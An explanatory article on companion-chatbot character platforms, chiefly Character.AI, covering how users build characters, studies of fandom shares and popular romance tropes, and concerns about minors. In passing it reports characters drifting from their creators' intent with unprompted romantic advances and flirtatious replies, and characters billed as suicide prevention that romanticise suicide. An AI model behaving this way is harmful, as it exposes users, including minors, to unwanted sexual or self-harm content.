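# Minors and youth-appealing characters on companion chatbot platforms

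## What is a character platform, and who makes the characters?

A character platform is an online service where users write chatbot characters and publish them for other users to talk to. Character.AI, one of the largest, offers text conversations with video-game heroes, pop singers, historical figures, school bullies and imaginary husbands. Each character is a written persona acted out by a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people write on the platform, cites figures showing that the site had more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters by 2025. Minors, meaning people under 18, were a large group among those users until late 2025, and parents, regulators and courts have asked who is responsible for the messages they receive from characters.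 The question is difficult partly because no single person writes those messages.

Character platforms are one kind of companion chatbot service, which companies build for continuing personal or emotional exchange rather than for tasks. Replika, another companion app, gives each user one chatbot to customise, and its maker advertises it as an empathetic friend. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and studies of usage logs show that people use it mainly for tasks such as programming and writing, as Lee and Joseph (2026) note in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. New users of Character.AI find a catalogue of characters made by other users. Lee and Joseph therefore class the site as part social media and part chatbot service. Members have profiles and follow each other, but they interact almost entirely through the characters they publish. The distinction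 between general assistants and character platforms is becoming less clear, since OpenAI has also begun to let people use chatbots made by other ChatGPT users.

The word "companion" fits only loosely here. Kieserman and colleagues found that the most popular characters set up a particular situation, often a romantic one, which is much narrower than the lasting, partner-like relationship lawmakers tend to have in mind. The main rivals are Chai, JanitorAI, SpicyChat, CrushOn and Talkie, and their content rules differ. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes Chai as uncensored in *Chai AI* and lists its minimum age as 18.

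### From form to conversation

The user who writes a character is called its creator. Suppose a fan of an invented video game, *Saltlamp*, wants to talk to a minor figure in it, an old lighthouse keeper named Bodil. The fan opens Character.AI's creation page, which has five text fields. Kieserman and colleagues recorded the fields and their limits as of 2025. The last column shows what the fan might type.

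| Field | Limit (letters and spaces) | Purpose | The fan's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | Heads the chat and the public listing | Bodil of Saltlamp |
| Tagline | 50 | A subtitle for people browsing | Keeps the light. Makes terrible tea. |
| Description | 500 | Up to a paragraph about the character | Bodil has run the lighthouse for forty years. She loves sea charts and distrusts the harbour council. |
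| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | The opening message of every new chat | The lamp has gone out again. Bodil hands you a spanner. "You're the new assistant? Hold this." |
| Definition | 32,000 | Instructions on behaviour and replies | Dry, patient, never leaves the island. Backstory and sample lines follow. |

The greeting, the opening message that a creator writes, usually does the most to define a character. It sets the scene for the user and gives the model the start of the text it has to continue. In the sample that Lee and Joseph collected between July 2024 and January 2025, only 33 percent of characters had a description and 4 percent a definition. The second figure may be too low, because creators can keep the definition private. Still, many creators provide little more than a name, a subtitle and an opening scene, and the model fills in the rest. For a famous character, it can draw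 on whatever its training data included about the original.

Some greetings just introduce the character or ask the user a question. The company's sample text in the greeting field instead starts a story in which a neighbour has knocked, says his power is out, and will not leave.

After writing the text, the fan can add a picture, a voice and up to five tags, and can let the model vary the greeting for each new chat. A basic keyword filter screens the entries for slurs and profanity, though not reliably. Kieserman and colleagues found a character whose creator had described it as a paedophile, reported it to the company, and found it still online several months later. Finally, the fan chooses who can see the character. A private character is visible only to its creator, an unlisted one is open to anyone with the link, and a public one appears in search. Characters are public by default, and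 Bodil's creator keeps that setting.

The platform then passes the text to the language model. To find out which fields the model receives, Kieserman and colleagues built 40 copies of a test character and wrote its age, 21, into one field of each: the tagline in ten copies, the description in ten, the greeting in ten and the definition in ten. When asked its age, the character answered correctly 39 times and declined to answer once. So the model receives all four fields, including the tagline, which looks like promotional text. On JanitorAI, by contrast, the public biography plays no part in the chatbot, according to the company's guide, *The Basics*.

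Other users can now find Bodil through search, through a shared link, or on the home page if the platform features her there. Her public page shows a count of interactions, which is the number of messages exchanged with her across all users, so a few devoted fans can raise it a lot. The company's choices about what to display may also affect the count. Kieserman and colleagues report that characters listed in Character.AI's site map, an index page the company has since withdrawn, had a median of about 20,000 interactions, compared with 469 for other public characters by the listed creators. It is unclear whether the listing brought the traffic or the company listed characters that were already popular.

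A stranger searches for the game and opens a chat with Bodil, which begins with the spanner in the stranger's hand. They type that they would rather look at the charts. The model continues the scene by having Bodil grumble, unroll a map of a reef and complain that her brother drew it badly. The game has no such reef, and neither the game nor anything her creator typed mentions a brother. If the stranger asks about him, the model will probably invent a name and a grievance for him. Somebody else who opens a chat with Bodil that evening starts again from the broken lamp.

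### Who writes the replies?

The company, the character's creator and the user all shaped that brother. The company supplies the model and its filters, and can change both without consulting anyone. Character.AI tightened its filters over several years, and users on Reddit told each other that replies now stopped halfway through and that favourite characters had become dull, although nobody had rewritten them. The creator writes the persona and the opening scene. The user then writes messages, and can also rate the replies and fill in a "persona" of their own, with a name and a background. *Social Chatbots and Character* (Bell, 2026) treats such characters as collaborative writing between human and machine, in which the user's input partly determines the replies.

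The model can invent details about a character on its own. In a small trial described in *AI, gaming fandom, and reshaping the fan fiction landscape*, Tomlinson (2026) used Talkie to chat with a user-made version of Cullen, a character from the *Dragon Age* games. The character reminisced about missions with a colleague that never happened in any of the games, though they were plausible and fit the games' lore. Neither Tomlinson nor, as far as one can tell, the character's creator had supplied them.

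A creator's text states how a character should behave, but the character may not follow it, as Kieserman and colleagues note about their own data. In the second half of their experiment, they built 50 more copies of the test character with conflicting ages in different fields, such as 21 in one and 61 in another. Some fields seemed to outrank others, but not consistently, and copies with more contradictions were more likely to give an age that appeared in no field. In one test chat, the character answered the question about age flirtatiously. Reddit users also described characters drifting from their intended behavior. One user complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal, and others encountered romantic advances in the middle of family stories. Some creators warn in the greeting that they cannot fully control what follows.

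The experiment tested a single fact with a single question, so it cannot show how well a temperament or a boundary holds up over a conversation of several hours. Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether a violent or gentle description reliably produces a character to match. The large surveys of character text are good evidence of what creators want and what they offer to others, but these gaps make them much weaker evidence of what a fifteen-year-old went on to read.

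Shared authorship also makes it harder to assign blame for a harmful chat. Some Reddit users blamed the company, some blamed creators who did not know what they were doing, and others blamed the person in the chat, who they assumed had provoked it. Kieserman and colleagues distinguish Character.AI from ordinary sites that host user-made content, because the company's own model generates the sentence that may do harm. That seems right for individual replies, but the creator is still responsible for a good deal, since a greeting can put the user in a dangerous or sexual scene before the model generates anything.

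### Fandoms, tropes and older kinds of fan writing

A fandom is the community of fans of a fictional work, a performer or a sport, along with the material they draw on. Bodil belongs to the *Saltlamp* fandom, and fandom characters make up between a quarter and well over half of the characters that researchers have sampled. A trope is a plot or relationship pattern that recurs across stories, such as a secret crush at school. The same trope can appear in several fandoms and in characters with no fandom. Bodil's greeting uses one of the older tropes, in which a gruff veteran is stuck with a clueless apprentice.

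These practices predate chatbots. Fans have long written fan fiction, their own stories about borrowed characters, and published it on sites such as Archive of Our Own and Wattpad. Others have improvised scenes together in character, by live text, on LiveJournal, Reddit, Discord and dedicated forums. Two habits from fan fiction carry over to chatbots almost unchanged. In a self-insert story, the writer appears among the characters. In a "y/n" story, short for "your name", the writer leaves the protagonist blank so that the reader can take the role. A chatbot greeting in which "you" are handed a spanner works in much the same way. A user quoted by Tomlinson called Character.AI "interactive Wattpad".

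Her evidence comes from forum discussions among users of two chatbot apps and fans of three games, so it reflects only people keen enough to post. Talkie's users made and played with the same sorts of characters but hardly ever described this as fan fiction, which suggests that the label depends partly on who uses a platform as well as on what they do there.

Character platforms give readers more control than fan fiction does. Someone browsing fan fiction can search for a pairing they like but has to accept the story as written, while a platform user can steer it line by line and let the model take over when they run out of ideas. Forum users told each other that they preferred this to role-play with people, who may judge them and have to be free at the same time. But fan fiction writers form friendships by reviewing each other's work, Lee and Joseph point out, and a writer who turns to a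 model for feedback may miss out on that exchange. Some fans also object that the models may have learned from their stories without permission or credit.

Another difference probably matters more for young users. A story on Archive of Our Own is a finished text that its author can tag and other people can read and comment on. A chat with Bodil is private, and the model generates each reply during the conversation, so nobody can check it beforehand.

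### A short chronology of Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021, and the platform opened to the public in September 2022. Its terms of service barred children under 13, or under 16 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, according to the copy on ConductAtlas, a website that monitors such documents. In October 2025, facing lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). In open-ended chat, users talk freely with a character instead of choosing from a fixed set of options.

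The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). On 2 December it named a buyer that intends to keep the platform running. The buyer will receive existing users' accounts, characters and chat histories, except those of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

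## How many characters come from fandoms, and from which ones?

Two research teams have estimated how many Character.AI characters come from fandoms, and their estimates differ widely. Much of the difference comes from how the teams collected characters and what they accepted as evidence of a fandom. They agree more closely on the leading fandoms, which both found to be mostly anime (Japanese animation) and video games.

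### Collecting the characters

Character.AI gives researchers no direct access to its data, so both teams wrote programs that followed links from page to page on the site. Lee and Joseph collected a snowball sample, starting in July 2024 with the users whose characters were on the home page. Their program visited each user's page, then the pages of the users that person followed, and so on until January 2025, when it had visited more than two-thirds of the users it had found. It took up to five characters at random from each user and ended with about 3 million characters and 1.27 million users.

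They then excluded non-English greetings and those of 50 letters or fewer, most of which were just a hello, leaving 2,135,118 greetings. A fault in the program also dropped nearly 194,000 characters with long greetings, so elaborate opening scenes are probably under-represented.

Kieserman and colleagues collected most of the 840,161 character pages listed in the company's site map on 21 April 2025, then collected the other public characters from each creator's page. By August they had 5,761,412 characters from 337,863 creators, roughly a third of all those said to be on the platform. They analysed 2,468 of them, in two samples. The popular sample combines the 1,000 English characters with the most interactions and the 1,000 with the most likes, for a total of 1,468 after removing duplicates. The random sample has 1,000 English characters drawn from the whole collection. The typical character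 had about 29 million interactions in the popular sample and about 800 in the random sample.

The two collections are biased in different ways. A creator with 300 public characters could contribute at most five to Lee and Joseph's data but all 300 to the other collection, which averages 17 characters per creator. But a program that finds users through lists of followed accounts will seldom find people whom nobody follows, and Lee and Joseph acknowledge that they may have too many popular or very active creators. Kieserman and colleagues depended on which characters the company chose to list. Both collections omit private characters, and people may well make different characters when they don't plan to share them.

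### From names to fandoms

Greetings seldom name the work they borrow from. More often they mention a character the reader has to recognise, sometimes in a setting unrelated to the original. Lee and Joseph therefore looked only at names, in five steps.

1. **Extract the names.** A language-processing program picked out the names of people and the titles of works in every greeting. They added the chatbot's own name to the list.
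2. **Link names that occur together.** They kept names found in more than 25 greetings and linked two names if they shared a greeting more than three times, and more often than chance would explain. This produced a network of 14,101 names.
3. **Cluster the network.** An algorithm divided the network into groups of closely linked names. Harry, Hermione and Draco would fall into one group because creators keep putting them in the same scenes. There were 589 groups with at least five names.
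4. **Assign fandoms.** Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each sorted the names in every group into fandoms and marked names such as "Lyle", which could belong anywhere, as ambiguous. Google's model then combined the three answers, keeping a fandom only where at least two agreed.
5. **Check by hand.** One of the two researchers reviewed the output and settled the final labels, which tied 6,179 names to more than 500 fandoms.

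With that list, they could score any greeting. If a greeting mentioned two Marvel heroes and one from DC Comics, they would score it as two-thirds Marvel and one-third DC. Adding someone called Lyle would not change the score, because ambiguous names do not count.

The method misses small fandoms because a name must appear in more than 25 greetings to enter the network. If fans of a hypothetical game called *Saltlamp* had made only ten characters, its lighthouse keeper, Bodil, would be counted as having no fandom, even though players would recognize her.

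### A quarter or a half?

On the loosest count, 53.8 percent of the greetings contain at least one name from the list. But Lee and Joseph noted in the first version of their paper, from May 2025, that "Harry" is likely to turn up in greetings that have nothing to do with Harry Potter. Their strict rule therefore requires either a fandom name of two or more words, such as "Harry Potter", or at least two names from the same fandom, as in the greeting with two Marvel heroes. Under this rule, the share falls to 25.5 percent.

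To test the method, two annotators read 150 greetings, 30 from each of five groups that differed in the number and length of the matched names. When a longer name or several names had matched, the annotators always found a fandom, and 92 percent of the time it was the one the method had assigned. They found a fandom even in half of the greetings with no matched name.

The annotators found a fandom in 83 percent of the 150 greetings, and the method found one in 80 percent. Lee and Joseph find these totals somewhat reassuring, but the sample gave equal weight to all five groups, so greetings with strong matches made up three-fifths of it, compared with about a quarter of the full data. The table combines the annotators' findings with the actual size of each group.

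| Names matched in the greeting | Share of all greetings | Annotators found a fandom in |
|---|---|---|
| A longer name, or two from one fandom | 25.5% | 100% |
| A weaker match, usually one single-word name | 28.3% | 65% |
| None | 46.2% | 50% |

Weighted this way, about 67 percent of the greetings would belong to a fandom. Lee and Joseph do not make this calculation, and with only 30 greetings in a group, it could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Still, their own check suggests that 53.8 percent is too low, although they warn that it may be too high.

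The estimate also varied considerably with the method. In the first version, Lee and Joseph analysed the same greetings but used a smaller network and didn't count the chatbot's own name. They found a fandom name in 44.8 percent of greetings, or 8.1 percent under their strictest test, which accepted only names of two or more words.

### The leading fandoms

The ranking of fandoms depends much less on such choices. Lee and Joseph ranked them by interactions with the characters that passed the strict rule, which totaled 22.3 billion. They call these interactions "chats", but the counter records messages, so there were probably far fewer conversations.

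| Type of fandom | Share of fandom interactions |
|---|---|
| Animation, including anime | 39% |
| Video games | 17% |
| Fictional universes that span several media | 12.7% |
| K-pop (Korean pop groups) | 6.6% |
| Celebrities, many of them YouTubers | 2.4% |
| Athletes | 1.1% |

Television, other music, novels, films, history and a few smaller types make up the rest. The first version used a looser rule and about half as many fandoms, and gave 38 percent for animation, 19.8 percent for games and 12 percent for fictional universes.

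The largest fandom is *My Hero Academia*, an anime set in a school for superheroes. *Jujutsu Kaisen*, an anime about sorcerers who fight curses, comes second, followed by the military shooting game *Call of Duty*, the anime *Demon Slayer* and Harry Potter. The next five are the game *Genshin Impact*, the anime *Attack on Titan* and *Bungo Stray Dogs*, the K-pop group BTS, and the animated *Spider-Verse* films. Even *My Hero Academia* accounts for well under a tenth of fandom interactions.

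Individual characters are another matter. About 48,000 characters, or 1.6 percent of those collected, account for more than 80 percent of all interactions, while the median character has 373. Any ranking by interactions therefore mostly describes a thin layer of very successful characters. These were the ten most used in Lee and Joseph's data:

| Character | Interactions (millions) | Fandom |
|---|---|---|
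| Scaramouche | 457 | *Genshin Impact* |
| Sukuna | 333 | *Jujutsu Kaisen* |
| Levi Ackerman | 286 | *Attack on Titan* |
| Alice the Bully | 259 | None |
| Ghost | 235 | *Call of Duty* |
| Katsuki Bakugo | 234 | *My Hero Academia* |
| Billionaire CEO | 215 | None |
| Isekai narrator | 210 | None (isekai stories send someone to another world) |
| Psychologist | 197 | None |
| Itoshi Rin | 182 | *Blue Lock*, a football anime |

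Six of the top ten characters come from fandoms. The first version also lists the next five, none of which are from fandoms: an "older cold man", a boss, a mafia husband, a group of male best friends and a bad-boy best friend. Fandom characters therefore make up 40 percent of the top fifteen, but they account for 51 percent of its interactions because they rank near the top.

The fandom shares appear to leave out some of the biggest characters. Sukuna's greeting, "Bow down before me, you fool", is shorter than the 50-letter minimum, and so is Ghost's. Scaramouche's greeting is long enough, but it names no other character, and one single-word name does not satisfy the strict rule. Together the three have about a billion interactions, so *Genshin Impact*, *Jujutsu Kaisen* and *Call of Duty* are probably somewhat bigger than their rankings suggest.

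The table is also not a reliable top ten for the whole platform. In 2025, Kieserman and colleagues recorded a *Jujutsu Kaisen* teacher with 842 million interactions, nearly twice Scaramouche's total. He may have become that popular after the earlier crawl ended, or the crawl may have reached his creator's page but missed him because it picked only five characters at random.

Characters based on real people had 2.2 billion interactions, about a tenth of the fandom total. Lee and Joseph seem to have got that figure by adding K-pop, celebrities and athletes. They put other musicians in a separate category, which had more interactions than celebrities did, so the true number is probably higher.

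### Fewer fandoms among the most popular characters

Kieserman and colleagues instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to identify fandoms. They gave it all the text fields of each character and asked it to name the fandom, if there was one. The model could draw on its own knowledge of books, games and series, so it did not need a list of names. The researchers also labelled 149 characters by hand, and the model was correct for 92 percent of those with a fandom and all of those without one.

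They found a fandom in 57 percent of the random sample. That is close to the upper end of Lee and Joseph's range and to the 67 percent that their annotators' findings imply. The methods and samples have little in common, which makes the rough agreement more convincing. Fandom characters are probably a majority of the public English-language characters on the site, and the widely repeated "one in four" is best treated as a minimum.

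In the popular sample, however, the share was only 39 percent. Chance could explain a few points of difference between samples of this size, but not eighteen. *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, a summary of the research by NYU's engineering school, Tandon, mentions only the lower figure, so its readers would not learn that fandom characters make up a larger share of what creators make than of the most popular characters.

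Kieserman and colleagues infer that popular characters are more likely to be original, meaning not taken from an existing work. Many still rely on stock situations, such as a forced marriage or a school bully. Neither study tested why original characters do better. One plausible reason is that anybody can start a chat with a billionaire boss, whereas a minor *Genshin Impact* villain appeals mainly to people who know the game. Duplication may also matter. If hundreds of fans each publish a Bakugo, they split his audience, and most versions get few interactions even though the character is very popular.

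The findings of *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, fit this second explanation. Most of the favourite characters that young users mentioned came from existing fandoms. Their favourites changed as series went in and out of fashion, and some preferred a whole cast in one chat, in role-plays set in the worlds of *Chainsaw Man* or *Evangelion*. With tastes this varied, users could spend a lot of time with fandom characters without putting many of them in the top thousand.

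The gap may also be partly an artefact of the site map. Kieserman and colleagues noticed that the map left out popular characters from well-known franchises, including Harry Potter, and popular imitations of real people such as Elon Musk. Collecting the listed creators' other characters recovered some of these, but only if the creator had at least one other character on the map. A popular Draco Malfoy would still be missing if it was its creator's only character. These omissions matter because Harry Potter is the fifth-largest fandom in Lee and Joseph's ranking.

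The known omissions are popular characters, so they would lower the 39 percent more than the 57 percent. But to close the gap completely, missing fandom characters would have to fill about 430 of the 1,468 places in the popular sample, and a few absent franchises are unlikely to account for that many. The reversal is probably real but smaller than it appears in the published figures.

It also doesn't show how much of people's time on the platform goes to fandom characters, because a character with 20 million interactions counts the same in the popular sample as one with 800 million. Lee and Joseph report interactions for fandom characters but give no matching total for all the characters they analysed.

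### Are other platforms similar?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for another character platform. The best opportunity so far was a safety study, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026), which sampled the 100 most popular characters and 100 random ones from each of 16 platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI, SpicyChat and Talkie. It labelled each character's age, gender, race, appearance and occupation, along with story features such as personality and relationship to the user, but not its fandom. The released data includes the characters' descriptions, so another team could add that label. JanitorAI would be a good place to start, because the study lists it at 102.8 million visits a month and ranks it second to Character.AI.

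The nearest comparison so far is *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which examines fiction that people wrote with ChatGPT, using a public collection of conversations called WildChat. The characters and worlds mentioned most often came from the games *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, *League of Legends* and *Freedom Planet*, and from the anime *Naruto*. None of these is among the fifteen leading fandoms on Character.AI. Anime and games may well be popular wherever people write fiction with a chatbot, but the titles seem to vary with the service and its users.

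A few very active users can also distort such a list. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, *Game of Thrones* and *Pokémon* joined *Naruto* and *Freedom Planet* at the top. Outsiders can't make the same correction using Character.AI's public counters.

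## What tropes do creators build into their characters?

A sorcerer from *Jujutsu Kaisen* and an original billionaire character can both open a chat as the cold husband the user had to marry. Researchers who want to compare such tropes across fandoms therefore need to look at more than characters' names. Two teams did this in different ways, and both found a great deal of romance, often with a man who has some power over the user. Their data date from 2024 and 2025, when minors could still chat freely on Character.AI.

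### Finding a plot without the names

Lee and Joseph reused the greetings in which they had looked for fandoms, but removed the clues by having a program replace every person's name and every work's title with the same blank marker. In Bodil's greeting, somebody unnamed would now hand the user a spanner because the lamp has gone out. The scene would still be about a gruff boss and a new assistant, but it could just as easily take place in a garage.

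A second program, called an embedding model, turned each greeting into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that work like coordinates. Greetings with similar meanings get similar coordinates even if they share few words, so a head chef scolding a trainee might land near Bodil. Lee and Joseph compressed each list to eight numbers, which makes clustering easier, and then ran an algorithm that could form a cluster wherever at least 250 greetings lay close together. Greetings in emptier regions got no trope.

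Both researchers then read the clusters separately and proposed labels, with suggestions from one of OpenAI's models. They also tried several versions of the procedure, and the broad themes appeared in all of them. But they left out 353,604 greetings of more than 500 letters, about a sixth of the total, because long greetings dominated the clusters. The results therefore miss the most elaborate opening scenes, which probably combine several tropes.

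To check the clusters, two annotators read 200 greetings, including 50 to which the model had assigned no trope. For each greeting, they chose from four tropes and "none of the above". If the model had assigned a trope, it was one of the four, and the other three were random. The annotators agreed with the model 69 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

In 81 percent of the disagreements, the model had assigned a trope and the annotators saw none of the four. These cases make up about a quarter of all the greetings. In at most another 6 percent of greetings, the annotators preferred a different trope. The method seldom confuses tropes as different as a mafia wedding and a school crush, but it often finds a trope where readers don't. The test was also fairly easy, since random alternatives are rarely close to the right answer.

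Lee and Joseph conclude that their estimates are useful "in relative, but not absolute, terms". Readers can reasonably believe that school crushes attract more interactions than scenes in bars, but can't rely on an exact percentage for either. Even the ranking is reliable only if the errors affect all tropes about equally, and the check was too small to establish that.

### The leading tropes

These were the fifteen largest clusters, in order of their share of all interactions:

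1. First encounters with strangers
2. High school friendships and secret crushes
3. Mafia romance and rivalries
4. Concerts and meetings with celebrities
5. Royal courts and arranged marriages
6. Other arranged marriages
7. College roommates
8. Adoptions of human-cat hybrids
9. Siblings and family
10. Emotional support
11. Basic introductions
12. Troubled relationships and fights with boyfriends
13. Potions that change someone's gender
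14. Bars and drinking
15. Adventures in the *Spider-Verse*

Even the first entry accounts for only about 4 percent of interactions, because the clusters are narrow and many greetings belong to none. The cluster boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. Arranged marriage appears twice and would rank higher as a single trope. The last entry is a fandom rather than a trope, and presumably appears because words such as "web" remained after the names were removed.

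The Billionaire CEO, one of the ten most used characters in the data, is an example of the top trope. Its story opens with the user walking through a busy city without looking where they are going. In the second trope, the most popular in romance, two students who are not yet in a relationship like each other but are too shy to admit it. Lee and Joseph describe these scenes as typically innocent, with awkwardness as the main obstacle.

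In the mafia and marriage tropes, the obstacle is usually the man, who may be a crime boss or a prince. One partner is happy with the marriage and the other is not. Kieserman and colleagues found a character called "Mafia Boss Fling" with 134 million interactions. Celebrity plots can work similarly. In one example from Kieserman and colleagues, the user is the overworked assistant of Jungkook, a singer in BTS, who flirts with the user but refuses to reduce the workload.

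The boyfriends and husbands in Lee and Joseph's clusters range from supportive and sensitive to jealous and abusive. The worst cheat, argue and behave aggressively towards the user. A milder, more comic type would rather play video games than pay attention to his girlfriend. Some boyfriends cling to the user, while others are distant and the user has to win their affection.

Other creators write about distress and identity. Users can vent to characters who act as therapists or good listeners. In the gender-swap scenes, a potion or spell lets the user try out another body without the practical barriers. Some greetings describe the user as transgender and begin with the user coming out or with someone discovering that they are wearing a binder, a garment that flattens the chest. In others, the user is autistic or has ADHD, and a partner comforts them when they are overwhelmed.

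In one smaller cluster, which Lee and Joseph call possibly alarming, someone discovers that the user has been self-harming and comforts them. They point out that in the identity and mental health scenes, another person often finds out and insists on helping without the user asking. That may appeal to people who find it hard to raise the subject themselves, and Lee and Joseph read these tropes as a way to get support with stigmatized experiences. They also suggest that women and minorities who lack support elsewhere may be more exposed to any risks of these chats.

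Reporters at the news site Futurism found characters whose profiles promised suicide prevention but whose role-plays romanticised suicide, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026).

### Popular and random characters compared

Clustering can identify common plots but cannot reliably show whether a relationship is unequal or possessive, so Kieserman and colleagues labelled characters by hand. Two researchers agreed on definitions, then labelled both the popular and random samples using all the text that creators had supplied. Their agreement score was 0.82, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They found some labels, including power imbalance, harder to apply than others.

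| Feature of the character | Popular sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| High-stakes situation | 10% | 10% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

The labels overlap, so a possessive mafia husband could count in several rows. They are also broader than they may sound:

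- **Intimate relationship** covers marriages, secret crushes and characters whom the text merely calls flirty. The intimacy can be physical or emotional, and only one side has to want it.
- **Power imbalance** can be financial, social or physical. The character might be the user's employer, a prince, or an enemy who has just destroyed the user's village.
- **Unhealthy attachment** means controlling or coercive behaviour. Creators often signal it with words such as "jealous", "obsessive" or "yandere", an anime term for someone whose love has become a dangerous obsession.
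- **Violence or abuse** includes shouting and humiliation as well as physical harm. It also includes violent occupations and characters who would kill to protect the user.
- **High-stakes situations** range from kidnappings to two people who have to share the only bed.

The 22 percent includes some soldiers and killers who are gentle only with the user, so it is not the share of popular characters who abuse the user. Kieserman and colleagues say the language is not overly graphic, though they found violence by characters towards users more common than violence by users towards characters.

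The figures for intimacy, though, may be too low. The researchers put unclear cases, 32 percent of the popular sample and 43 percent of the random one, in a "general" category. One greeting in that category gives the sexual orientation of the user's new roommates and almost nothing else about them. Only about one character in twenty was clearly non-intimate, and many of those were relatives. The researchers used a separate label, "taboo", for characters that suggested intimacy within a family or between an adult and a minor, such as a teacher and a pupil.

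Every feature except high-stakes situations is more common among popular characters, and the samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference is larger for the darker features than for romance. Intimate relationships are about a quarter more common in the popular sample, while unhealthy attachment is twice as common and organised crime is nearly three times as common.

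Users may prefer controlling men, but popular characters also seem to come with more detail, which could explain part of the difference. Their creators specified a gender in 88 percent of cases, against 76 percent in the random sample, and an age in 23 percent, against 16 percent. A longer description is more likely to include a jealous remark or a gun. Fandom characters, who are more common in the random sample, may also need less description because fans already know that a character is dangerous. Still, the equal figures for high-stakes situations suggest that detail is not the whole explanation, since more text should have raised those too.

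The company may also have featured these characters more prominently. The interaction count is the same whether a user who sends 200 messages to a possessive boyfriend character is enjoying his attention, arguing with him or trying to reform him.

### The user's place in the scene

To find out what role the greetings give the user, Lee and Joseph searched them for forms of the verb "to be" and recorded who was being described and how. From Bodil's question, "You're the new assistant?", their program would record "the new assistant" as a description of the user. It recorded descriptions of "he", "she", "they" or a named person separately.

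They then compared how often each phrase described the user with how often it described anyone else. The phrases most typical of other people include "boyfriend", "husband", "cold", "tall", "rude", "bully" and "older brother". The user is more often "late", "awake", "a new student", "married" or "okay". Other people in the greetings are regularly male, while the phrases typical of the user rarely indicate gender, with the exception of "pregnant", which is sometimes used.

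Lists like these are easy to over-interpret, so Lee and Joseph ran two further tests. In the first, they scored each phrase from weak to strong and from man to woman, using vectors that reflect how people use the words. They then compared the 100 phrases most typical of the user with the 100 most typical of others. On average, the user's phrases were weaker and more feminine, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The result held when they used up to 500 phrases.

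For the second test, two graduate students who did not know the study's purpose each read 300 random greetings and judged how the user compared with the other characters in the scene.

| Compared with the other characters, the user is | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Less powerful | 42.8% |
| More powerful | 16.8% |
| About the same, or unclear | 40.4% |
| More feminine | 33.3% |
| Less feminine | 9.7% |
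| About the same, or unclear | 57.0% |

The computer analysis and the human readers agree, so the pattern is probably real, but a large share of the greetings don't fit it. Those that do include some very mild cases. Alice the Bully puts the user in a weaker position by barging into them and calling them a dweeb, while Bodil does so by handing a new assistant a spanner.

The gender result may partly reflect who else is in the scene. Kieserman and colleagues found that 87 percent of popular characters with a stated gender included at least one man. A user whom the greeting barely describes may seem feminine next to a cold, tall husband.

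The greetings also don't show who is reading them. Lee and Joseph describe greetings that put "female users" in less powerful roles, but their data contain only the "you" that a creator imagined, and actual users may be nothing like it. For example, one user in a study of 22,374 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum described herself as a lesbian who sometimes plays romances with male characters, because "I'm not my character and it's fun" (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*).

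### Old romance plots in an interactive form

Lee and Joseph worry that these greetings subtly reinforce gender roles, and recommend research on the mental health of women who chat with more powerful male characters. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) give a stronger warning in *Invisible No More*, a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls. They are mainly concerned with role-play of sexual violence and abuse, which is far more extreme than most of the tropes described here. They argue that acting out such scenes can desensitise users, make abuse seem less serious and serve as a rehearsal for it.

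A user who plays the girlfriend of a possessive man might come to accept control as normal, while a user who plays the man might practise controlling a partner. The first worry applies more to the Character.AI greetings, which more often give the user the weaker role.

There is little direct evidence for McGlynn and colleagues' claims about desensitisation and rehearsal, which remain largely untested. They reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls, half of them about Replika. They blame researchers for failing to recognise such harms. If they are right, the shortage of findings does not mean the harms are rare.

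The usual reply is that romance readers have long enjoyed these plots. Mobsters and bikers are stock heroes of "bad boy" romance, and unequal power is a common theme. Kieserman and colleagues suspect that the kidnapping plots come from romantic fantasy novels such as *A Court of Thorns and Roses*, which rework old stories about a woman who falls in love with her captor. In NYU Tandon's summary of the research, Kieserman describes the characters as closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for companionship.

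Lee and Joseph similarly think that most of Character.AI is relatively benign fan fiction. They note that some feminist critics accuse the romance genre of reinforcing gender roles, while others see ways it can challenge male power. For the second view, they cite a 2018 article by Popova on consent in fan fiction about arranged marriage, a plot that appears twice among Lee and Joseph's leading clusters.

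The comparison shows that the tropes did not originate with chatbots but, as Lee and Joseph acknowledge, not that the tropes are harmless. The study that Kieserman and colleagues cite for the power imbalance in romance novels is about how to identify abuse in those novels. Learning that chatbots borrow from the novels is unlikely to reassure someone who thinks they romanticise control.

Chatbot characters differ from characters in novels partly in how their stories end, because the user can answer back. A novelist who introduces a cruel husband also decides whether he reforms, apologises or loses his wife. A chatbot's greeting introduces the husband but leaves the outcome open. In one random character's description, the husband is abusive and hates the user, who has suddenly found a way to make him fall in love. The user has to win him over in a chat with no fixed end, whereas a novel's reader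 would watch the heroine do it.

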